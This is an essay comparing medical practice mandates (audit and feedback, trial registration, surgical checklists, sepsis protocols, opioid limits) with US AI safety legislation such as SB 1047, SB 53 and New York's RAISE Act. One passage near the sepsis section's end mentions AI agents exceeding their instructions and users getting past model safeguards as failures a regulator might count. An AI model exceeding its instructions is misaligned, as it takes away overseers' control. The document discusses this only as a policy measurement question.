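### Feedback, respected colleagues and reminders

Trials avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which doctors receive help with a guideline, so advertising and other outside influences should affect both groups alike. The usual measure is the gain in percentage points. If doctors without help give the recommended treatment to 50 out of 100 suitable patients and doctors with help give it to 56, the gain is six points.

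The best-tested method is audit and feedback, in which someone measures how often a doctor follows a recommendation and tells the doctor the result. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, covered 292 trials with results up to June 2020 in *Audit and feedback* (2026). Another method is to have respected colleagues, known as local opinion leaders, teach and persuade others. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* (2019) covers 24 trials. Grimshaw and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of many methods, including reminders about a recommendation and outreach visits by a trained person to the doctor's workplace.

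| Method | Evidence for the figure | Typical gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 14 randomised comparisons | 14.1 |
| Local opinion leaders | 18 trials | 10.8 |
| Educational materials | 4 randomised comparisons | 8.1 |
| Audit and feedback, 2004 review | 5 randomised comparisons | 7.0 |
| Packages that include outreach visits | 13 randomised comparisons | 6.0 |
| Audit and feedback, 2026 review | 177 trials | 2.7 (median) or 6.2 (weighted average) |

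The two figures in the last row come from the same trials. The median gives every measured outcome equal weight, while the average gives larger trials more weight and rises when a few programmes do very well. A quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or got worse, and another quarter improved by at least 8.6 points.

The table can't reliably rank the methods, because the trials involved different doctors, conditions and starting points. Estimates based on a few studies can also change a lot. In 2004 the typical gain from feedback seemed to be seven points, based on five comparisons. The figure for educational materials conflicts with the view that sending out guidelines achieves little, but it comes from only four comparisons, and Grimshaw and colleagues rated the studies' overall quality as poor. In *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?*, Grimshaw and Eccles (2004)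 gave a median gain of 10% across the same body of research, but concluded that traditional ways of disseminating findings had failed to achieve the best care.

How organisers give the feedback seems to matter. In the 2026 review, gains were larger when doctors saw their own figures rather than their team's, when the feedback came with a specific plan for improvement, and when a colleague they already knew was involved. Comparing doctors with the best performers was associated with larger gains, but comparing them with the average wasn't, perhaps because a doctor slightly above average has no obvious reason to change. Repeated feedback was, unexpectedly, associated with smaller gains. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they are less certain than the overall effect.

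This gives some support to grading AI developers against the best existing practice, as Stelling and her colleagues did with their "peer ceiling". An index that compares companies only with the industry average may reassure those close to it.

In the trials of opinion leaders, researchers recruited respected doctors and asked them to promote a recommendation. Such doctors can change what others do, but this doesn't mean that they spread tetracycline unprompted in Illinois in 1954. The Cochrane reviewers also couldn't tell which of the leaders' activities worked, because most of the trials barely described those activities.

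Researchers disagree about whether combining methods works better than using one. Grimshaw and colleagues found no relationship between the number of components in a programme and its effect, but the 2026 review found larger gains from feedback when organisers added more support, such as training or reminders. The newer review includes far more trials of feedback, but organisers who can afford several kinds of support may also run better programmes, which could explain some of the larger gains.

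It may be harder to get doctors to stop doing something than to start. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six trials and found that feedback lowered the odds of low-value care by about 18%. That would, for example, reduce the share of patients who have an unnecessary test from 50% to about 45%. The reviewers had low confidence in the estimate, and the true effect could be close to zero.

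Almost all of these figures measure whether doctors followed a recommendation, and it is much less clear whether patients were healthier as a result. Only three of the opinion-leader trials provided usable figures on patients' health, and the reviewers judged that evidence too weak to support a conclusion.

### When journals refused unregistered trials

Companies and universities didn't always publish trials with disappointing results, so doctors who relied on published research got too favourable a picture of some drugs. Researchers badly wanted to publish in journals, and editors made it a condition that they publicly register a trial when it starts. Registration lets others notice if the results never appear.

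US law already required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions if the trials ran under a particular type of permit from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, had been open since 2000. In September 2004 the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, announced that its 11 member journals would go much further than the law. They would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the time the first patient joined. Researchers whose trials were already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

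Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after that deadline:

| Entries on ClinicalTrials.gov | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |
| Trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
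| Company studies without the FDA permit | 77 | 1,348 |

The total rose by 73% in under five months, with a spike in the weeks around 13 September. The last row is the best evidence that the journals caused the rise, because the law didn't require companies to register those studies. The rule also reached beyond the United States, and by October 59% of the universities, foundations and similar bodies registering trials were based in other countries.

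The count isn't a compliance rate, since nobody knew how many trials researchers had left unregistered. The entries also varied in quality. Merck gave a vague description in place of the drug's name in 120 of its 132 entries in May, but in only one of 184 by October. The registry let companies choose whether to state a trial's primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure, and they left this blank for 24% of the trials they added between the two dates. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 new entries and Novartis for only 8 of 239. Without a stated outcome, a company could measure several things and later emphasise whichever turned out best. The editors had tried to prevent thin entries that May with a further statement, *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), which addressed what counted as full registration.

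### The legal duty to post results

In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring sponsors, the organisations responsible for clinical trials, to post the results of certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until the government published detailed rules in 2016. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

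*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials in the registry whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4%.

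The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion, but they found no record of a fine or any other enforcement under the rules. An FDA official told them the agency's goal was voluntary compliance.

The FDA has become more active since then, mostly by writing letters. On 30 March 2026 it messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results, again seeking voluntary compliance. The law firm King & Spalding reports that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials the agency had analysed. That is lower than the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study, but it may not be an improvement, because the agency didn't say what period it had examined. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial* (Russo, 2026)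 reports that the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. A company that ignores such a letter can be fined up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

### Why the editors got further than the law

| | Journal editors' rule | US law on results |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fill in a form | Upload tables of results |
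| Due | Before the first patient joins | Within a year of the last main measurement |
| Who checks | An editor, when the paper arrives | The FDA, after the deadline |
| Penalty | The journal won't consider the paper | A fine, if the FDA pursues it |

The editors could put pressure on researchers because academics build careers on papers in leading journals, and companies use those papers to persuade doctors. Because the 11 journals acted together, an author rejected by one couldn't simply submit to another in the group. Thousands of lesser journals could still have taken the paper, but few researchers would plan a trial expecting to publish in one of them.

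Registration also took little work. Posting results takes more, and DeVito and colleagues' data suggest that this affects whether sponsors post on time. After they adjusted for other differences, the odds of posting on time were about twelve times as high for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials as for the quarter with the fewest. Large sponsors probably have staff who post results routinely, whereas a university researcher may do it once in several years.

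Journal editors check registration before they publish a paper, and they can enforce the rule by rejecting it. The FDA has to notice that a sponsor is late with its results, write to it, wait for an answer and decide whether the case justifies a penalty. Registration is also due before the first patient joins, so a researcher who skips it can't fix the mistake later, while a sponsor that misses the deadline for results can still post them after the FDA complains.

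The comparison is unfair to the law in one respect. Researchers register a trial before they know how it will turn out, and because they may want to publish a success, it makes sense to register every trial. A year after the trial ends, the sponsor knows the results, and if they are embarrassing, it may not want a journal article at all. Editors can't put pressure on a sponsor that doesn't want to publish, so only a regulator could have made it disclose the results.

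An AI gatekeeper could use the same method, for example by refusing to list a model until its developer had published a system card. Hugging Face could do this but leaves model cards optional. The largest developers would be harder to reach because they can sell access through their own websites, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon also own the cloud services that many business customers use. Large customers might have more power if several of them refused to buy any model without a system card, as the 11 journals refused to publish unregistered trials. They would have to demand the card before signing the contract.

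## What mandates did to checklists, sepsis care and opioid prescribing

Good treatment is harder to require than clinical trial registration, which takes little work and which journal editors can check. Hospitals have adopted some practices voluntarily in some places and under mandates in others, so researchers can compare the two. The best-studied examples are a surgical checklist, rules for treating sepsis, and limits on opioid prescribing.

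### Four ways of introducing a surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical checklist, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others make the team talk, for example about how much blood the surgeon expects the patient to lose. According to a review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), most surgical errors come from failures of communication, leadership and teamwork, so the talking may matter as much as the checks.

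Eight hospitals, in countries from Tanzania to the United States, tried the WHO surgical checklist first. A local study team at each one introduced it with lectures, written materials and direct guidance. Researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*). Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario, South Carolina and Scotland then introduced the checklist in different ways.

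| Place | How hospitals came to use it | What researchers compared | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | Joined a study, with a team on site | Patients before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario, 2010 | The province made them report their use of it | Three months before and three months after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| South Carolina, 2010 to 2013 | Volunteered for a programme with team training | 14 hospitals that finished the programme and 44 others | 3.38% to 2.84%, against 3.50% to 3.71% |
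| Scotland, from 2008 | Took part in a national patient-safety programme | Yearly deaths from 2000 to 2014 | 0.76% to 0.46% |

The death rates differ so much between places partly because the studies counted different operations (Ontario's included day surgery), so only the changes in the rates are worth comparing.

*International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Turley, Elam and Brindle, 2023) contrasts Ontario's rapid rollout, which had little organised support, with a 22% reduction in deaths in South Carolina. The 22% is the gap that opened between 14 hospitals and the others, as Alex Haynes and his colleagues reported in 2017. Deaths fell by about 16% in the 14 hospitals, and a slight rise in the others accounts for the rest of the gap. In Scotland, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) credited the checklist with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths.

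Ontario's hospitals soon reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. The study covered more than 215,000 procedures, so it would probably have detected a large benefit. A rough calculation from its figures puts the true change between no fall and a fall of about 18%, well short of what the pilot or the Scottish study found.

The evidence suggests that the checklist saves lives when hospitals choose it and train their staff but not when a government imposes it, though there are several other explanations for the results.

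The 14 South Carolina hospitals had finished a demanding voluntary programme that the 44 others either didn't join or dropped out of. Hospitals that finish such programmes probably have better managers, who may also have been improving other things. Scotland's programme included safety measures besides the checklist. The Ontario study covered only the first three months, and teams may need longer to change how they work together.

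The starting point also matters. When researchers analysed the pilot sites separately, deaths fell significantly only in Jordan and the Philippines. The Canadian hospital had all the pilot's support but showed no significant change in deaths or complications, though one hospital is limited evidence. Of the 18 studies of deaths that de Jager and colleagues reviewed, four found a significant fall, none of them in a developed country. The later Scottish and South Carolina results are exceptions to that pattern.

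Training alone may also account for some of the improvement. In a small American study, 23.6% of past patients had suffered an adverse event. The rate was 15.9% for patients whose surgical team had training but didn't use the checklist, and 8.2% for those whose team had both. Half of the improvement therefore appeared without the checklist, although only 73 patients were in the last group. In a British study, however, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after a teamwork course and six weeks of coaching, while they fell slightly in a comparison group.

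Reviewers can make this literature look better or worse by how they count. Qaiser and colleagues report that 12 of their 13 studies found fewer deaths, but they can only have reached 12 by including Ontario's non-significant fall. Only four of the 25 studies in the earlier review had a comparison group from the same period, which is a serious weakness because surgery was getting safer anyway. In Auckland, for example, outcomes improved steadily from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist.

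Turley and colleagues interviewed 51 surgeons, nurses, anaesthetists and administrators in five rich countries about how the checklist was introduced. A Canadian administrator recalled the instruction as "You'll do it or else." A New Zealand administrator said surgeons there accepted the list because they had helped decide what was on it. Some teams had moved the question about blood loss to a time when the surgeon was listening, or to a meeting early enough to order blood. Staff who inherited a fixed list often didn't know whether anyone had changed it. These are volunteers' impressions, and they don't show that patients did better where staff had a say.

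### New York's sepsis rule

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it can kill within days. In April 2012 Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old New Yorker, cut his arm in gym class and died of sepsis after his paediatrician and an emergency department missed the signs. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* (Sheikh, Chechulina and colleagues, 2024) describes how his parents, who were politically well connected, campaigned for a rule. New York issued one in 2013.

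The rule requires every acute-care hospital to have a written protocol for recognising and treating sepsis, which includes giving antibiotics within three hours. Hospitals must also train their staff to use the protocol, and report to the state how often staff follow it and how many patients die.

Levy, Gesten and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality Changes Associated with Mandated Public Reporting for Sepsis*, analysed 91,357 cases from 183 hospitals between April 2014 and June 2016. Among the 81% of patients whom staff had put on the protocol, the death rate fell from 28.8% to 24.4% after adjustment for how ill patients were. The odds of dying didn't change for the other patients, but they fell for all patients combined.

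The study had no hospitals outside New York to compare with, and sepsis death rates can fall even if care doesn't improve, because hospitals that look harder for sepsis find milder cases. A programme that Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, ran in its own hospitals shows how large this effect can be. *Kaiser Permanente Northern California sepsis mortality reduction initiative* reports that sepsis deaths fell from 24.6% to 11.5% of cases between 2008 and 2010, while sepsis diagnoses rose from 35.7 to 98.3 per 1,000 admissions.

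| Per 1,000 admissions | March 2008 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a sepsis diagnosis | 35.7 | 98.3 |
| Share of them who died | 24.6% | 11.5% |
| Deaths among them | 8.8 | 11.3 |

Kaiser's sepsis death rate halved, yet more patients died with a sepsis diagnosis than before. Deaths from all causes in its hospitals fell by 14%, so its care probably improved, but by much less than the fall in the sepsis death rate suggests. In New York, the share of patients in septic shock and several other signs of severity stayed stable, so milder cases are a less likely explanation for the lower death rate there.

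The stronger evidence comes from Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults*. They used about a million admissions from 2011 to 2015 to compare New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rule at the time. They identified sepsis from billing codes and checked that New York's hospitals hadn't started using those codes more often.

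| Deaths in hospital within 30 days | Before the rule | After the rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | 4.3 points |
| Four comparison states | 22.0% | 19.1% | 2.9 points |

By simple subtraction, deaths fell 1.4 points more in New York than elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimate is larger, with deaths in New York 3.2 points lower than expected by the summer of 2015 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). The two figures differ mainly because deaths had been falling more slowly in New York than elsewhere before 2013, and the model assumes this would have continued. If New York's hospitals were about to catch up anyway, the adjusted estimate is too high.

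The timing is also a little odd, because the model shows a fall of 2.0 points in the quarter when the state issued the rule, almost a year before hospitals had to start reporting. Publicity about Rory Staunton's death might have made doctors more alert, or the model's forecast might have been off from the start. When the comparison included only states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

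I would not reject the result over this, since the estimated effect was in the same direction in all ten quarters after the rule. It is still the best evidence that a treatment mandate saved lives. But New York started with a higher sepsis death rate than its neighbours, and Kahn and colleagues warn that a state with good sepsis care might gain much less.

The rule may also have had a drawback. In 2014 a large trial suggested that many sepsis patients didn't need a central line, a tube into a large vein that doctors use for monitoring. Hospitals in the comparison states cut back on the lines faster than New York's did. Kahn and colleagues think the rule may have encouraged close monitoring just as the evidence for it was weakening.

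### The federal sepsis measure

The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, introduced a sepsis measure called SEP-1 in October 2015, just after Kahn and colleagues' data end. Hospitals must report how often their staff complete a set of steps on time. Within three hours, staff must take blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics, give fluids to the sickest patients and measure lactate, a substance whose blood level rises when organs are in trouble. More steps are due within six hours.

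In 2017, 87% of hospitals sent in the required data, but on average they had completed every step for only 49% of patients, according to figures cited in *State-level hospital compliance with and performance in the Centers for Medicaid* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019).

*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) covered 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. It avoided the problem of milder cases by identifying sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results instead of doctors' diagnoses.

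| Outcome | Before SEP-1 | After SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 24 hours | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| Died in hospital | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Discharged to a hospice | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Died in hospital or discharged to a hospice | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Lactate testing was already becoming more common, and it jumped when the measure began. Use of the strongest antibiotics kept rising at its earlier rate. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, and discharges to hospices rose by about the same amount.

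The study found no visible benefit from SEP-1, but it can't rule out a moderate one. SEP-1 applied across the country at once, so there was no comparison group. After adjustment, the plausible effects range from about five percentage points fewer deaths to about four points more, which easily includes an effect as large as New York's.

### What differed between the two sepsis mandates

| | New York | SEP-1 |
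|---|---|---|
| Hospitals must | Write a protocol, train staff and report | Report |
| Treatment steps | Required core, with room for each hospital's own protocol | The same set for every hospital |
| Patients | Adults and children | Adults |
| Deaths | Reported to the state, which ranks hospitals publicly | Not part of the measure |
| Money at stake | None | Part of the yearly rise in Medicare payments, for hospitals that don't report |

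New York got its better result without fines or bonuses, so the threat of losing money doesn't explain it. The state required each hospital's chief executive and chief medical officer to confirm that the hospital was complying. Each quarter, nurses working for the state's contractor audited a random tenth of the cases, and hospitals received figures comparing them with the state average. This kind of audit and feedback has a modest but well-tested effect on doctors.

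Before drafting the rule, New York's officials had also asked doctors and hospital associations what care they wanted patients to receive. The officials kept the list of required data short and told hospitals they expected to revise it. By 2021 they were on the tenth version. SEP-1 requires similar but not identical data, so New York's hospitals have had to record some of the same care twice.

We can't tell which of these differences mattered, since New York introduced everything at once. A better test would compare states that require sepsis protocols with states that chose voluntary collaboration. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, counted three states in the first group (New York, New Jersey and Illinois) and fifteen in the second.

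### How advice on opioids became a ceiling

In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Overprescribing had helped cause an epidemic of addiction and overdose. The guideline was voluntary and meant mainly for family doctors, and it excluded cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care.

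Two of its twelve recommendations contained numbers that proved easy to copy. One covered how many days of opioids to prescribe for short-term pain, and the other covered the daily dose, expressed as the equivalent amount of morphine. For example, 60 milligrams of oxycodone a day counts as 90 milligrams of morphine.

| Situation | The CDC's advice in 2016 | What others made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term pain | Three days is often enough, and more than seven rarely needed | State laws capping first prescriptions, often at seven days |
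| Raising a dose for chronic pain | Avoid going to 90 units or more, or justify it carefully | Insurers refusing higher doses without special approval |
| Patients already on high doses | Discuss the risks, and taper slowly with those who agree | Some clinics cutting doses quickly or dropping patients |

Massachusetts capped first opioid prescriptions for adults at seven days on 14 March 2016, the day before the CDC published its prescribing guideline, though a draft had been public for months. By October 2018, 33 states had passed laws that limited or guided opioid prescribing. Florida and Kentucky allowed only three days for most short-term pain. Most state limits covered new prescriptions for short-term pain. Ceilings on daily doses came more often from insurers, pharmacies and public insurance programmes. In early 2018, Medicare officials proposed that pharmacies block daily doses equivalent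 to 90 milligrams of morphine or more unless the insurer made an exception. After doctors and patients objected, they required only that the pharmacist check with the prescriber.

A hypothetical patient has taken 120 units a day for ten years and works full time. The CDC's advice about reaching 90 units was for doctors deciding whether to raise a dose, and this patient passed that level long ago. Under the guideline, the doctor would review the risks with the patient and might well leave the dose unchanged, but a pharmacy computer with a 90-unit limit would reject the prescription.

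In April 2019 Deborah Dowell, Tamara Haegerich and Roger Chou, who wrote the CDC's opioid guideline, warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that some policies claiming to follow it went beyond its recommendations. They objected to hard limits on dose and duration, and to abrupt cuts for patients already taking opioids. The CDC's revised guideline of November 2022 stated that its recommendations should not be applied as inflexible standards, and took the numbers out of them. State limits stayed in force unless legislators changed them.

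Cutting doses can also be dangerous. A 2021 study led by Alicia Agnoli followed 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high doses. Overdoses were about 1.7 times as frequent after doctors began reducing a patient's dose as in periods without a reduction. Doctors may have been more likely to reduce doses for patients who already worried them, so the reductions may not have caused all of the extra overdoses. The study also doesn't show how many reductions were due to a law or an insurer's rule.

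Laws that set fixed limits on opioid prescriptions seem to have added little, though the case for them was reasonable. Doctors had overprescribed for years despite plenty of advice, and limiting first prescriptions means fewer leftover pills and fewer people who start long-term use by accident. But prescribing had been falling since 2012, and it fell faster after the voluntary guideline came out (Bohnert et al., 2018). McGinty et al. (2022) compared states with and without prescribing laws and found that the changes attributable to the laws were small and not statistically significant.

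### The part that officials can count

Legislators and insurers need rules that someone can check from a distance. Outsiders could check whether an Ontario team had used the checklist, whether staff had measured lactate under SEP-1, and how many units of opioids a day a doctor had prescribed. They could not check whether a nurse felt able to interrupt the surgeon, whether a doctor suspected sepsis early enough, or whether the dose suited the patient. Hospitals can therefore comply without doing the part that helps, much as Dutch municipalities adopted disclosure policies without fixing the flaws people reported.

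Suppose that half of a region's surgical teams already use the checklist by choice, and 90% of those have the full conversation. A mandate then brings in the other half, but only 20% of them have the full conversation. Recorded use doubles from 50 to 100 in every 100 operations, while full use rises only from 45 to 55. A study of the mandate would find a small benefit at most, even if the checklist worked well for every team that used it properly. In a British study of 6,714 patients, the complication rate was 11.2% when the team completed the checklist and 16.9% when it didn't, which fits this account. But teams may skip items in difficult operations, which go wrong more often anyway.

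A rule with a measurable target can also do harm if doctors apply it to the wrong patients. An editor's note published with Kahn and colleagues' study describes a standard from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that patients with pneumonia should get antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Several studies had linked early treatment with better outcomes, and the target affected what hospitals were paid. Later research found that doctors were diagnosing pneumonia in more patients who didn't have it and giving them antibiotics they didn't need. The Joint Commission revised the rule.

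### Does reporting outcomes solve the problem?

New York required hospitals to report deaths, which was closer to what everyone cared about, so a hospital that completed its protocol forms but treated patients badly would still have to report its deaths. This may be why a mandate worked there, and it suggests that legislators can leave hospitals some freedom over methods if they measure results.

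Other attempts to publish results have been less successful. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a 2016 review, describes a study of 137 American hospitals in which state laws on publishing infection figures did not measurably improve infection rates. It also reports that Medicare's public website of hospital quality data did not reduce deaths from heart attacks or pneumonia beyond existing trends, and reduced deaths from heart failure only modestly. Publication alone may not be enough, since New York combined it with protocols, training and audits.

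Hospitals can also lower their death rate without saving anyone. New York ranks hospitals on deaths in hospital, which fall if more dying patients leave for a hospice. Kahn and colleagues also used deaths in hospital, and found no sign that New York hospitals were sending more patients to nursing or rehabilitation facilities, but they had no separate figures for hospices.

Whether a hospital ranks as a poor performer on sepsis deaths can depend on which deaths are counted. For *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality*, Law, Bosch and colleagues (2024) studied 2.5 million older patients in intensive care. Hospitals that treat many poor patients had a higher death rate in hospital than others, but not within 30 days of admission, partly because they discharged fewer people to hospices. Of the 174 such hospitals that ranked as poor performers on deaths in hospital, 88 no longer did when the researchers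 counted all deaths within 30 days.

A regulator who wanted to do the same for AI would need an outcome common enough to give each developer a meaningful rate. New York's hospitals reported more than 113,000 sepsis cases in 27 months, but the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare. Smaller failures, such as users getting past a model's safeguards or agents exceeding their instructions, happen often enough. But developers would have to define and look for these failures in the same way, or the company that searched hardest would seem to have the most dangerous models.

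## Which safety practices become law, and which do not

AI safety laws in the United States mostly require developers to publish documents that the largest of them were already publishing. Legislators proposed much more, including annual audits, a duty to be able to shut a model down, and checks on the customers of large data centres. The bills that governors signed left out most of these duties.

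### Five routes from practice to law

The simplest route is a statute that holds a company to its own published document. California's SB 53 does this, and its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 computing operations, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside testers.
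2. It must then do what the framework describes.
3. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so.
4. If it breaks its own framework or makes such a statement, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

California sets no thresholds and no minimum standard for the safeguards. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for two weeks before release, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model without outside testing, probably only the first has broken the law.

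The EU chose co-regulation, in which legislators set broad duties and a separate code fills in the detail. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives few specifics. Independent experts drafted the code of practice, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

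According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Act doesn't require outside evaluators but the code does, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified experts. Industry complained that this went beyond the Act, but Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

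A law can also refer to standards that others write. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". That last phrase could cover the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, which would give the Forum some influence over what its members must address under the law.

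Governments can require a practice of the companies they buy from, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. The White House budget office's December 2025 memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* directs federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards from companies that sell them language models. A developer that doesn't want federal customers can ignore the requirement, so it works more like a gatekeeper rule than a statute.

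Courts can make a practice a legal duty without legislation. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into harbour. The owners pointed out that most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

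If someone injured through an AI model sued its developer for negligence, both sides could use other developers' safety frameworks as evidence. A developer that tested less than its rivals would have a weaker defense, but one that tested as much as they did could still lose. The California Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face breach may not settle how courts will weigh such evidence in AI cases, because it relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law rather than negligence.

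### What SB 1047 would have required

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, came close to writing the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* into statute. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. A court could have considered whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of its peers, but the comparison would have been "relevant but not conclusive".

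The bill would have required much more than documentation. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a detailed safety protocol, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

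The maximum fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer that spent $200 million on computing would have risked a fine of up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million after that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that its rules applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention the audits, the shutdown duty or the checks on computing customers.

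Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Governor Newsom would work with AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on an evidence-based approach. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It then shrank a good deal in the last weeks before the legislature voted. The Assembly committee listed the changes since it had last approved the bill:

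| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version the legislature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after an annual recommendation |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
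| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

The committee said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless it changed. Anthropic supported it, along with many civil society and labour groups. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) describes AI companies as divided and notes that Anthropic would have preferred a consistent federal approach.

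Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The new law doesn't address the main objection in his veto message, because it keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test that gives smaller companies lighter duties. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. SB 53's duties are also lighter than the vetoed bill's, and that difference explains his two decisions better than his stated reasons do.

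### New York and Illinois start from California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The version it passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators had already dropped the bill's original requirement for outside audits and its protections for whistleblowers.

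Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text nearly identical to SB 53 (City & State New York, 2025) and reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

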